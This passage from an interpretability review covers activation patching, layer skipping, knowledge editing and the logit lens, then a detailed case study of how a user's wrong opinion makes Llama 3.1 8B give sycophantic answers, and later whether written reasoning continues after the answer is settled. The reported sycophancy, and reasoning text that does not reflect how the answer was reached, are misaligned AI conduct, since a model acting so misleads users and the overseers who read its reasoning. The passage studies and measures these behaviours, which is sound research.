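| Twin, at the final position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Changing the state at the opinion's own position stops affecting the output at the layer where changing the state at the final position starts to affect it. Measuring both effects layer by layer in a real model is a good way to check where the transfer happens. If the first effect falls several layers before the second rises, the information was probably held at a third position, such as the end of a sentence, in the layers between.

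Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also altered the hidden states of all the earlier tokens at once. On the capitals questions, replacing these states with random vectors of the same length did little harm in roughly the top 30% of layers. Freezing the states, so that all later layers used the same version of them, did no harm from about the middle of the network onward.

Other tasks gave different results. On simple sums, a model trained for maths tolerated random vectors only in about the top 10% of layers, and switching off attention from any layer upwards reduced its accuracy to chance. On a reading comprehension test, Mistral 7B needed updated states for the earlier tokens until layer 30. The layer at which the final position has all the information it needs therefore has to be measured for each task.

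### Skipping, swapping and erasing layers

To skip a layer, one passes the state that enters it straight to the next layer. Skipping each layer of the toy model in turn gives these logit differences:

| Layer skipped | Plain run | Opinion run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | −8 |
| Layer 1 | 8 | −8 |
| Layer 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 4 | 4 | −4 |

Skipping layer 1, which makes the largest update, changes nothing. Layer 3 is essential in both runs because the model has no preference without it. Layer 2 matters only in the opinion run, so it is the only layer specific to the opinion. If we tested only that run, layers 2 and 3 would both look important, so skip tests need a prompt pair too.

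Swapping two layers tests whether their order matters. In the opinion run, swapping layers 2 and 3 restores the right answer, because layer 3 then acts before the opinion arrives. Swapping layers 1 and 2 has no effect.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn and swapped each neighbouring pair in several sizes of GPT-2 and Pythia. The models typically kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Middle layers were the most robust, and swapping two of them did less damage than deleting one. Interfering with the first layer ruined every model's predictions.

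The model needs the first layer for all prompts, so we can learn little about any particular piece of information from that layer's importance. The robustness of the middle layers isn't evidence that information bypasses them, because an average over a million tokens of ordinary text can hide a layer that is decisive for a few prompts.

Csordás and colleagues measured what skipping a layer does to the rest of the computation. For each later layer, they compared its normal update u with its update u′ after the skip, using

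‖u − u′‖ / ‖u‖.

They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts, in case a layer was needed only rarely. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half changed later updates much less than skipping one in the first half, but affected the predicted token about as much. They concluded that the late layers make largely independent improvements to the current prediction.

They then skipped layers only at the tokens before a randomly chosen point and looked at the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half had hardly any effect, apart from a few at the very top. Late layers therefore matter for predicting the next token, but their output at one token has little effect on the predictions at later tokens.

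In a related test, called residual erasure, they replaced the state of one token with an average state from many prompts. On an arithmetic question, erasing tokens affected the answer of Llama 3.1 8B until about the middle of the network and had little effect after that. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's results on sums suggest a later point, possibly because putting random vectors at all tokens disturbs the model much more than putting an average state at one.

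Both studies suggest caution about differences that appear in late layers at an earlier token, because later attention may never read them.

### When other layers compensate

The most common objection to removal tests is that the rest of the model adapts. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss "backup" heads, which do little in normal runs but take over when another head fails. In one earlier study, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a head that contributed 1 to the logit difference would seem to contribute only 0.3.

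Layers also adjust to one another in ordinary runs. Patrawala and colleagues found that many layers partly reverse the update made by the layer before them. In the three OLMo models they followed through training, this behaviour was absent early on and appeared during pretraining, so the models learned it. Skipping a layer in such a model also changes the next layer's correction, and the test measures the combined effect.

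A small effect after removing a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer doesn't matter. One remedy is to remove the layer while holding the later layers' updates at their original values. Comparing the result with that of an ordinary removal shows how much the later layers responded. Replacing the whole state at a position avoids part of the problem, because none of the earlier layers' work at that position remains to compensate, but later attention can still retrieve the original information from elsewhere in the prompt.

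Another remedy is to replace two components together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether the effect of head B stays the same after a change to an earlier head A. If A′ and B′ are the replaced outputs and y is the logit difference, the answer is

[ y(A′, B′) − y(A′, B) ] − [ y(A, B′) − y(A, B) ].

The formula gives 0 if B's effect does not depend on A. Suppose instead that either head alone is enough to keep y at 8, and y drops to −8 only when both are replaced. Replacing B then changes nothing if A is intact but lowers y by 16 if A has already been replaced, so the formula gives −16. Ordinary patching can't provide these numbers because it replaces one head and lets the other respond.

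The number of possible interactions that patching one head at a time misses grows quickly with the number of heads. Kadu and colleagues consider polynomials of up to third degree in the heads' outputs, with linear connections between the heads. Single-head patches can determine only 7 of the 10 coefficients for two heads and 16 of the 56 for five.

Possible interactions may still be small in practice. Kadu and colleagues tested two heads in GPT-2 small that help identify who receives an object in sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. They treat this result as exploratory, and it covers only one connection in a small model, but it suggests that single patches are sometimes accurate enough.

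### When the patched state is unnatural

A patched run can contain a combination of states that no prompt would produce. Grant and colleagues show that this happens easily when one replaces only part of a state. Suppose that all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. In their experiments, three popular methods that change or reconstruct parts of a state also moved it away from the natural distribution.

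Whether an unnatural state matters depends on the later layers. In the toy model's opinion run, replacing only a after layer 3 gives (2, 1, 5), which never occurs naturally because a is positive only when b is 0. This does no harm here because layer 4 ignores b. But if layer 4 had an extra rule that applied only when a was positive and b was 1, the patched run would trigger it even though no natural run could. The investigator might then mistake the rule's effect for part of the model's normal computation.

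Researchers disagree about how often real patches work through such dormant pathways. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that patching part of a state can succeed this way, and Wu and colleagues disputed that this is common. Grant and colleagues found that a training penalty kept the patched states of a 7-billion-parameter model closer to natural ones without reducing the method's accuracy. The penalty makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out in any given case.

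Replacing a whole state with one from a closely matched prompt is safer, because the model produced the new state while running normally. The new state may still conflict with the states at other positions, so it helps to repeat the test with several source prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this to setting states to zero or to an average, which tends to move the model further from its normal operation.

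### Why the located layer may not be the best one to edit

In GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, causal tracing was a poor guide to which layer to edit to change a fact. Meng and colleagues had developed ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by editing the weights of one feed-forward block, on the assumption that the best layer to edit is the one where tracing finds that the model recalls the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption on 652 facts known to GPT-J. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

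Hase and colleagues also tried to predict editing success across layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. This small gain is less striking because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points when they repeated the analysis with other editing methods and goals, where the choice of layer explained less.

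Later studies found mixed evidence on how well causal tracing predicts which layers are best to edit. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited biographical facts in GPT-2 XL with a newer version of ROME. Accuracy was 0.89 when they chose the best layer for each fact, 0.83 with the best single layer for all facts, and 0.69 with the layer that causal tracing suggested. Tracing still did better than choosing layers at random. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing and editing in LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The correlation between the two measures across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

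Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows where a run carries information and editing shows where one can override it, so they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. The toy model supports this, because an edit that makes layer 4 add 8 to *a* would change the opinion run's final −4 to 4 and restore the right answer, even though layer 4 has nothing to do with the opinion.

A successful edit is poor evidence that the investigator has found the right location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes edits to 16 attention heads that were supposed to hold a model's representation of truthfulness. Further tests showed that the success of these edits was no evidence that the representation was in those heads, although the edits had worked so well that they seemed to confirm it.

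An edit can also change how the model reaches its answer. Benz and colleagues used ROME at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to make the model output Germany as Elon Musk's birthplace. Before the edit, no token related to South Africa appeared in the logit lens's top ten until layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" ranked first by layer 24.

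## A worked case: a user's wrong opinion

Several research groups have studied how a user's wrong opinion changes a model's answers, which they call sycophancy. Many of them used Meta's 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and took their questions from MMLU. Their prompts include a remark such as "I believe the answer is B", where B is wrong. The layers they name range from about 12 to 32, mostly because they measured different things.

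### How often the opinion changes the answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, put an opinion before each MMLU question and asked seven models to reply with a single letter. The opinion always named a randomly chosen wrong option. The models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates overstate the opinion's effect, because a model would sometimes pick the same wrong option without it. A model that gets 40% of the questions wrong without an opinion would match a random wrong option on about 13% of all questions.

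Some prompts also stated the user's level as beginner, intermediate or advanced. Wang and colleagues report that this changed agreement by at most 4.4% in any model, but their table shows a range of 7.2 percentage points for Pythia 6.9B. Llama agreed with 48.7% of opinions from beginners and 45.8% of those from advanced users.

Expertise mattered more when the prompt attributed the opinion to someone else. Llama then agreed with beginners 23.9% of the time and with advanced people 35.3% of the time. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) reports a much larger effect with hints on medical exam questions. When a "Board-Certified Physician" favoured a wrong answer, Llama's accuracy fell to 15%, but the same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect. Joswin et al. suggest that models may discount what users say about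 their own expertise, which fits the larger effect of expertise on third-person opinions.

### What the lens shows

To find where the preference changes, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at the final position and gave each option x the score

score(x) = (s(x) − s_min) / (s_max − s_min),

where s(x) is the option's logit, and s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest logits among the four options. In the early layers, the right answer and the user's answer scored about the same. They separated between layers 16 and 19, and the paper puts the turning point near layer 19. In the opinion run, the right answer never took a clear lead, so the lens gives no sign that the model first chose the right answer and then abandoned it. The score always runs from 0 to 1, even when the four logits are nearly equal, so it can't show how strong a preference is.

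They also measured the KL divergence between the lens predictions in the two runs. It rose sharply near layer 23, which they interpret as a second stage in which the internal representation changes more deeply. But they computed the divergence from lens readings too, so it isn't an independent measurement of the state. It may have risen late only because the lens gave the four letters little probability until then. Suppose the right letter has 90% of the letters' combined probability in the plain run and the user's letter has 10%, and these shares are swapped in the opinion run. If the four letters have all the probability, the divergence is 2.5 bits. If they have only 1% and the rest of the vocabulary is the same in both runs, it is 0.025 bits, although the preference has reversed just as completely.

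Joswin and colleagues looked for the first layer from which the hinted answer stays at least 5 percentage points ahead of the right one. With the physician's hint, this was layer 17 in Llama. They also trained probes to recover the right letter from states without a hint, then applied them to states with one. On questions where the hint had changed the answer, the probes' accuracy fell to almost zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing. They concluded that the hint had erased the model's knowledge of the right answer.

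That conclusion is too strong. In the training data, the right letter was usually the letter the model was about to give, so the probes may have learned to detect the model's choice. Such probes would fail whenever the model chose wrongly, even if the state still contained the right answer in another direction.

### The patch at the last layer

Wang and colleagues tested causation by patching Llama at layer 32, where they found the largest divergence. Copying the state from the opinion run into the plain run raised agreement to 47%. Copying the plain state into the opinion run reduced agreement by 36%, which presumably means percentage points.

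Layer 32 is the model's last, so these patches had to reproduce the answers of the runs that supplied the states. The 47% is Llama's usual rate of agreement, which was 45.8–48.7% without patching in prompts that stated the user's expertise. The drop is also predictable. If Llama gets a third of the questions wrong when the prompt contains no opinion, it would match the user's option on about 11% of all questions, which is 36 points below 47%. The patches are a useful check of the software, but the figures would have been the same whichever layer the opinion had entered at.

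The paper's claim that models do not encode expertise has a similar weakness. It relies on the hidden states for the three levels of expertise overlapping at layer 32, the last layer. Some overlap is expected there because the answers were similar at all three levels. The states at an earlier layer may still differ between a beginner and an expert.

### Swapping the labels as a control

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, patched the final position at every layer. In one of their examples, the right answer is (D) helium, but the user believes it is (B) hydrogen. Each prompt ends with the start of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is the letter the model chooses.

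Copying the plain state into the opinion run could restore D either by removing the opinion or by supplying the finished answer. To tell which, Chen and colleagues added a third run with no opinion, in which the labels of helium and hydrogen are swapped but the texts stay in place.

| | Plain run | Opinion run | Label-swapped run |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's stated answer | None | B | None |
| Label of helium (right) | D | D | B |
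| Label of hydrogen (wrong) | B | B | D |
| Model's answer | D | B | B |

The model answers B in both the second and third runs, but B is correct only in the third. That run has swapped labels and no user opinion to remove, so a patch can restore D there only by changing how the model finds the correct letter or by supplying the letter itself.

In the label-swapped run, patching had almost no effect up to layer 16, and then the recovery score jumped at layer 17. The lens gave the same layer. In the plain run, the right letter's probability among the four letters rose from 23% at layer 16 to more than 40% at layer 17. But in the opinion run, the recovery score began to rise around layer 12, so for about five layers the final position contained something that affected the answer but did not show up in the lens. The same is true of the opinion in the toy model after layer 2.

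The jump at layer 17 is well defined. Chen and colleagues looked for the last layer at which the median recovery score stayed below 0.1, and any threshold from 0.050 to 0.131 would have given layer 16. The onset at layer 12 is less precise because they read it from a curve that rises gradually.

The studies also number layers differently. Chen and colleagues start from 0, so their layer 17 is the eighteenth layer. Wang and colleagues go up to 32, so they must start from 1 or count the embedding as layer 0. A difference of one layer between two papers may therefore be due only to the numbering.

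### The heads that carry the opinion

Chen and colleagues patched one attention head at a time to find which heads were responsible. From layer 17 on, the same heads mattered in both the opinion run and the label-swapped run, with a correlation of 0.85 between their effects. They call these answer retrieval heads. Before layer 17, the correlation was only 0.26, and some heads, which they call opinion heads, had a strong effect only in the opinion run. The low correlation adds little to the evidence from these strong effects, because patching had almost no effect on the label-swapped run before layer 17, so the differences between heads in that run may be mostly noise.

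Probes on the heads' outputs support the distinction. In the opinion run, the opinion heads encoded the user's answer strongly and the right answer only weakly. The retrieval heads encoded whichever answer the model was going to give.

In Llama, only a few attention heads transmit the user's opinion. The analysis used only questions where the opinion had changed the answer, so agreement with the user was 100% before patching. Patching the four most important opinion heads reduced it to 13.5%. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, patching ten heads reduced it to 18.6% and 23.0% respectively, so the opinion seems to be spread across more heads in those models.

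Chen and colleagues also ablated heads by setting their outputs to zero. Ablating a single opinion head in Llama raised accuracy in the opinion run by up to 44% and lowered it in the plain run by at most 6%. Ablation is a cruder test than patching because it removes everything the head does, whereas patching removes only what differs between the two runs. But ablation is closer to what a developer would do to reduce sycophancy.

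An opinion head could carry the answer itself ("hydrogen") or only a reference to it ("the option the user named"). To find out which, Chen and colleagues copied heads' outputs between unrelated questions from TriviaQA, which has no answer options. Outputs from retrieval heads substantially raised the probability of the other question's wrong answer, while those from opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect. This suggests that opinion heads mostly carry a reference. In a separate test on MMLU, the strongest heads in both groups had similar effects within their own prompts, so weaker opinion heads probably don't fully explain the gap.

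In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) describe the retrieval step in more detail. They gave the older Llama 3 8B an argument for a wrong answer and found one especially important head, also in layer 17. Restoring this head's output from a run without the argument raised the probability of the right answer by 47 percentage points, and restoring only its attention weights raised it by 42 points. The head therefore seems to copy whichever option it attends to, and persuasion mostly redirects its attention.

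In this experiment, earlier heads had marked the options at the options' own positions, and the layer-17 head read those marks. Patching the final position before layer 17 would miss information travelling this way. Information can take this route only if it appears in the prompt before the options do. The options' states could therefore contain information from the argument that Sun and colleagues used, which came before the options, but not from the hints that Joswin and colleagues used, which came after them.

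### Other wordings, and "Are you sure?"

The opinion heads might respond only to a letter in the prompt. Chen and colleagues repeated the head-by-head patching with other kinds of prompts and compared the effects of the early heads:

| Kind of prompt | Correlation with the comparison setting | Top ten heads shared |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form questions from TriviaQA | 0.85 | 8 |
| Opinion given after the model's first answer | 0.73 | 8 |
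| Opinion that describes the answer without naming it | 0.86 | 8 |
| "Are you sure?" | 0.27 | 4 |

The first three rows compare each prompt with the original multiple-choice setting. In the third row, the user might describe hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element", so the heads can't simply be copying a word or letter. The last row compares pushback that names no answer with pushback that names one.

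Asking "Are you sure?" seems to work through a different mechanism. Several of the heads that mattered only for this kind of pushback strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer once the user had questioned it. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer, which allows the model to give a different one. The probes show that the heads encode the original answer, and the patches show that they contribute to the model's change of answer, but neither directly shows suppression.

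Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the same kind of pushback in two smaller models. In Gemma 3 4B, a probe on the residual stream at layer 15 distinguished sycophantic from other replies with 99.6% accuracy. But using the probes' directions to push the model away from sycophancy raised its accuracy after the user's challenge only from 42.6% to 46.9%. Doing the same to selected attention heads raised it to 53.6%, so again a place where a probe worked well was not the best place to intervene.

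### Do opinions act late?

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, also found causal effects at layers before the lens showed the wrong answer, this time with pressure from other AI models. They gave the same Llama model 400 humanities questions from MMLU, each with arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. The arguments changed the model's answer on 75.75% of the questions, compared with 44% when a user simply insisted on the wrong answer. Patching in states from runs without the arguments had no effect at layers 10 to 12, but restored about 38% of the right answer's lost probability at layer 14, 87% at layer 16 and 96.8% from layer 18 on. The lens first favoured the wrong answer at layer 17.

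The later onset, at layer 14 instead of 12, may be due to the different prompts. It may also be due to the measure, because Kumarappan and Mujoo tracked the probability of the right answer instead of the logit difference. If a patch raises the logit difference from −8 to −4, and full recovery would be 8, the recovery score is 0.25, but the probability of the right answer has risen only from 0.03% to 1.8%.

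| Study and method | Layer | Sense of "determined" |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: patch into the opinion run | From about 12 | Causally effective (opinion or answer) |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo: patch into the run with other models' arguments | From 14 | Causally effective (arguments or answer) |
| Chen and colleagues: patch into the label-swapped run | 17 | Causally effective (finding the answer) |
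| Chen and colleagues: lens on the four letters | 17 | Readable |
| Joswin and colleagues: lens, lasting lead for the hinted answer | 17 | Settled (between two answers) |
| Wang and colleagues: lens score | About 19 | Readable |
| Wang and colleagues: divergence of lens predictions | About 23 | Readable (whole vocabulary) |
| Wang and colleagues: patch at the last layer | 32 | Causally effective, but guaranteed by the method |

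The answer becomes readable at about the same depth in all these studies, and *The Hard Decision Layer* gave a similar value, 18, for this model on two datasets without opinions. Wang and colleagues were therefore right that the preference for the user's answer appears in the later part of the network. But their broader conclusion, that this is where the opinion overrides the model's learned knowledge, does not follow from lens readings, and the later patching results contradict it. By layer 17, the opinion has already been affecting the final position for several layers. More accurately, the opinion arrives around the middle of the network and influences which answer the model then retrieves.

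The opinion may first reach the final position before layer 12. If some of it arrived at layer 8, replacing the state there might have no effect, because attention in later layers could bring it in again. Copying the state after layer 12 from the opinion run into the plain run would test whether that state is enough to change the answer. Joswin and colleagues in effect ran this test at the layer where the hinted answer takes its lasting lead. For each question, they added the difference between the hinted and plain states to the plain state, which gives exactly the hinted state. This changed 63–82% of the answers to the hinted letter across their three models.

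Adding the average difference over all questions changed at most 7%. They take this as evidence that the signal depends on each question's content. But the hinted letter also varied between questions, so averaging would largely cancel a signal that meant only "choose B" or "choose C".

None of these studies trained a probe at each layer to detect whether the user had stated an opinion, so the table has no layer for the weakest sense, *present*. That layer could be earlier than layer 12.

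### How far the result extends

Chen and colleagues used only questions that met three conditions, which makes the causal comparison cleaner but limits what it covers. The model had to answer correctly without an opinion, keep choosing the right content after every swap of labels or texts, and change its answer for at least one of the three possible wrong opinions. Of the questions that met the first two conditions, 32.8% also met the third. A single opinion chosen at random would have changed the answer on between 11% and 33% of those same questions. On the questions that failed the third condition, the opinion may reach the final position at the same layer without changing the answer, or it may not reach that position at all.

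The agreement rates in the two main studies also cover different sets of questions. Wang and colleagues included questions that Llama would have got wrong anyway, whereas Chen and colleagues kept only questions it could answer.

The models in the later study had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and most of its tests used multiple-choice questions. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examined twelve models with up to 72 billion parameters, but it doesn't show whether larger models have the same opinion heads. It compared wrong opinions with correct ones, so any activity that only registers an opinion largely cancels out, leaving mainly the difference between true and false opinions. Accordingly, many of the heads it found also distinguished true from false statements, including 21 of the top 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised agreement from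 28% to 81%, whereas agreement fell when Chen and colleagues removed opinion heads. The two studies seem to have found different parts of the process, one that carries the user's answer and one that helps the model resist it.

The findings also conflict about which components matter. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that attention carried the effect in layers 14 to 18 and that the feed-forward blocks there contributed almost nothing. Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, attributes sycophancy in ten of eleven models to a single weight matrix in one feed-forward block. Both could be right if that block lies outside layers 14 to 18 or acts mainly at other positions.

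Results for factual questions do not necessarily apply to matters of taste or politics. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes to detect when Llama 3.1 8B gave in to a user. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of claim, factual or opinion, had an AUROC of 0.91–0.92. When they were tested on the other kind, the AUROC fell to 0.61–0.70. Probes transferred much better in Gemma 3 12B, so not all models separate the two kinds this much.

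The opinion heads may not be specific to users' opinions either. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B shares seven of its ten strongest early heads with the instruction-trained version, although the heads that are strongest after instruction training have less than half as much effect in the base version. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that an intervention against sycophancy also made models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Chen and colleagues found that ablating the opinion heads preserved most of the model's accuracy on plain questions, but those questions contain no claim to accept or reject. A further test would be to ablate the same heads when the user states the right answer to questions the model gets wrong.

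## Locating the answer when the model reasons in writing first

In most of the experiments on users' opinions, the model replied with a single letter, so one forward pass (one run through all the layers) produced the answer. Many current models write out their reasoning first, which takes a new forward pass for every token. A layer profile at the final position covers only the last of these passes. If the model wrote "so it must be B" three hundred tokens earlier, the lens may show "B" emerging at layer 25 of the last pass, but that layer is probably copying the letter from the model's earlier text.

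### Searching by layer and position

When a model reasons in writing first, the search covers both layers and positions in the text. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) worked with a 48-layer model whose responses averaged 4,208 tokens, or about 200,000 hidden states per response. Researchers therefore often read states only at the end of each sentence or paragraph.

In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), Gemma 3 4B had to work out, step by step, the capital of the country that contains a particular landmark. At the question mark, before the model had written any reasoning, the logit lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 27 of 34.

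A readable value at some position still may not affect the answer. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a three-layer model that reasons in six hidden vectors instead of words. From three input numbers it computes

s = x₁·x₂ + 1, then answer = s·x₃ + 1 (both modulo 50).

The lens could read s at all six steps. Liang and Pan then gave the model a wrong x₂ and patched in states from a correct run, one position at a time. Patching the marker just before the six steps, at the best layer, restored every answer. Patching step 1 restored about 80% of answers, step 2 up to about 70%, and the later steps none.

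They conclude that the computation that matters happens early. But patching step 1 also corrects the later steps that depend on it, whereas patching step 4 leaves the wrong value at steps 1 to 3, where the answer position can still read it. In another test, they allowed the answer position to attend to only one step, and step 3 or step 4 alone recovered most of the accuracy. Those steps therefore hold a usable value, although patching them one at a time had no effect.

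### Testing the answer after each step

Four kinds of test can follow an answer through written reasoning:

| Test | Procedure | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | Cut the reasoning after a step, add "Therefore, the final answer is", and record the answer | Input–output |
| Resampling | Cut the reasoning there and let the model finish it many times | Input–output |
| Editing | Change or replace a step, then use either test above | Input–output |
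| Lens or probe | Read the answer from the hidden state at the end of the step | Internal |

The first three don't need hidden states, but they do need a service that lets the user supply the beginning of the model's reasoning.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forced answers and probes with a second language model that read the text so far and judged whether it had reached an answer. On MMLU questions, the forced answers and probes usually matched DeepSeek-R1's final choice from the start, long before the text showed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The average difference in rate of improvement between the probe and the second model was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. With forced answers instead of the probe, the differences were 0.505 and 0.010, so an investigator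 would have reached the same conclusion without internal access. The contrast between the two question sets was weaker in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

A forced answer shows what the model would answer if it stopped reasoning now, which may differ from the answer it would reach by continuing. Bogdan and colleagues asked a model how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 takes only three bits (110). A forced answer at that point would probably be 20, even if the model usually corrects itself later.

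Resampling takes such corrections into account. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations with a given sentence and 100 in which the model wrote something else there, and defined the sentence's importance as

KL( answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it ),

using only replacements that differed clearly in meaning. Forced answers gave the most weight to sentences that carry out calculations. Resampling gave more weight to those that set a plan or express doubt, presumably because the calculations often follow from the plan. The method is expensive, since 100 continuations for each sentence of an average 144-sentence response already come to 14,400.

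The model may also restate a deleted idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text, and counted the attempts. They found that handwritten insertions usually changed a model's decisions much less than sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated in that context. A handwritten edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the step doesn't matter.

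### When the answer settles in the text

The settling layer has a counterpart along the text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, consider questions with two possible answers and compute, at each token t,

δ(t) = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where the probabilities are those of complete verdicts such as "Verdict: yes". The commitment time is the first token from which the favoured answer matches the final one and never changes before the verdict appears. At that token, δ must also be at least 2 in size, which corresponds to 88% confidence. On simple arithmetic questions, a small Qwen model met this condition 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict on average, in responses where the verdict came after about 37 to 54 tokens.

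If the software always picks the most probable token, stopping the model partway through its reasoning and letting it continue can't show when the answer settled. The model will produce the same text and the same answer wherever it is stopped, even after the first token.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of a model's reasoning and defined the boundary as the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20B after 43–68%. Some sentence always has the largest rise, just as some layer always has the steepest fall in average rank, but in every trace confidence stayed above the halfway mark after the boundary, and the forced answers almost always matched the final one. They kept only traces where the reasoning raised confidence by at least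 0.5 overall. This guarantees a large total rise but not a sudden one, yet the rise was concentrated in one sentence. In gpt-oss-20B, the largest single rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

To test whether the text after the boundary mattered, they altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20B's solutions to competition maths problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they changed numbers after the boundary, and in 61% when they cut the text at the boundary and changed numbers before it. This supports the claim that the later text is mostly unnecessary, but the comparison is uneven. The answers are whole numbers, so if the model has written its answer just before the boundary, changing numbers there can change the answer itself. When the changes come after the boundary, the written answer remains intact and the model can copy it.

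A model can also lose a correct answer that it could give earlier. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that models could often answer arithmetic problems directly from the prompt but did worse when interrupted partway through their reasoning. When only answers that stayed correct to the end were counted, the models committed to an answer near the end of the text.

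### What a probe reads during reasoning

A probe's position in the text affects what its success means. A probe placed after the reasoning may detect an answer that the model has copied from the text, as *Why2Speak* (2026) warns, while one placed during the reasoning may detect the next word instead of the final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), probes were at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote its final answer in the conclusion, and reached 0.857 one token before. A probe trained at positions where the model was about to mention a different candidate recovered that candidate far more accurately than the eventual answer. This pattern held in two model families, but with another model and task, the final answer was easier to recover. Testing probes just before the model mentions an option it will later reject helps show whether they detect the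 final answer or the next word.

A probe on a single token can also miss the answer. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes had near-chance accuracy at all layers, while probes that combined the states of many tokens worked in the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), probes on the first few tokens of the reasoning worked best between the middle and the last layer, for instance at layer 48 of 64 in a Qwen3 model.

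### Timing the answer against the written steps

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to measure how often written reasoning continues after the model has reached its answer. They tested nine models on seven sets of questions. At the end of each reasoning step, they counted the model as committed if the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the text had already stated that answer. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Of about 168,000 mismatches, the most common kind (58.0%) was a step at which the lens reading barely changed. The researchers interpret these steps as text written after the model had committed to its answer.

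The agreement rate is hard to interpret. Suppose a model states the answer only in the last of ten steps. If the lens never shows the answer, the two measures agree on nine steps, but if it shows the answer throughout, they agree on only one. Both measures also track only the correct answer, so a model that settles early on a wrong one never counts as committed. The lens predicts the next token, which after most sentences is the start of another sentence, so a low reading doesn't mean the model has no answer yet. Patchscopes, a method that decodes a state by inserting it into another prompt, disagreed with the lens on about a quarter of the steps, nearly always because it detected the answer where the lens did not.

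Tests on the text give stronger support. Replacing the text at steps that fell only into the 58% category changed accuracy by −0.002, which is within the noise, whereas replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more. Cutting off the reasoning at one of these steps also gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step. This second result is less convincing because these steps may come later on average, which would leave more of the reasoning intact.

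Across layers, the answer's probability was near chance at first, rose through the middle and often jumped near the top. To test whether this signal affects the output, Li and colleagues took the answer token's direction in the unembedding, d, scaled to length 1, and changed the state to

h − α·(h·d)·d.

They tried α = 1, 3, 5 and 10 at four layers between 50% and 97% of the way up, and reported the strength that changed the answer's probability most. These are the largest shares of answers that switched between right and wrong:

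| Model and task | Questions | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths problems | 60 | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled to 7B, planning problems | 60 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled to 32B, planning problems | 20 | 55% |

Li and colleagues call this ablation, but only α = 1 removes the direction. The state's component along d is multiplied by (1 − α), so α = 3 reverses and doubles it, and α = 10 reverses it and makes it nine times as large. Near the top of the network, this reversal lowers the answer token's score almost directly. One would therefore expect the effect in the 32B model to peak in the late layers, as it did, whether or not those layers form the answer. A patch after the last layer always succeeds for the same reason. With only 20 questions, the 55% is also uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

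### Is agreement with the user fixed before the reasoning?

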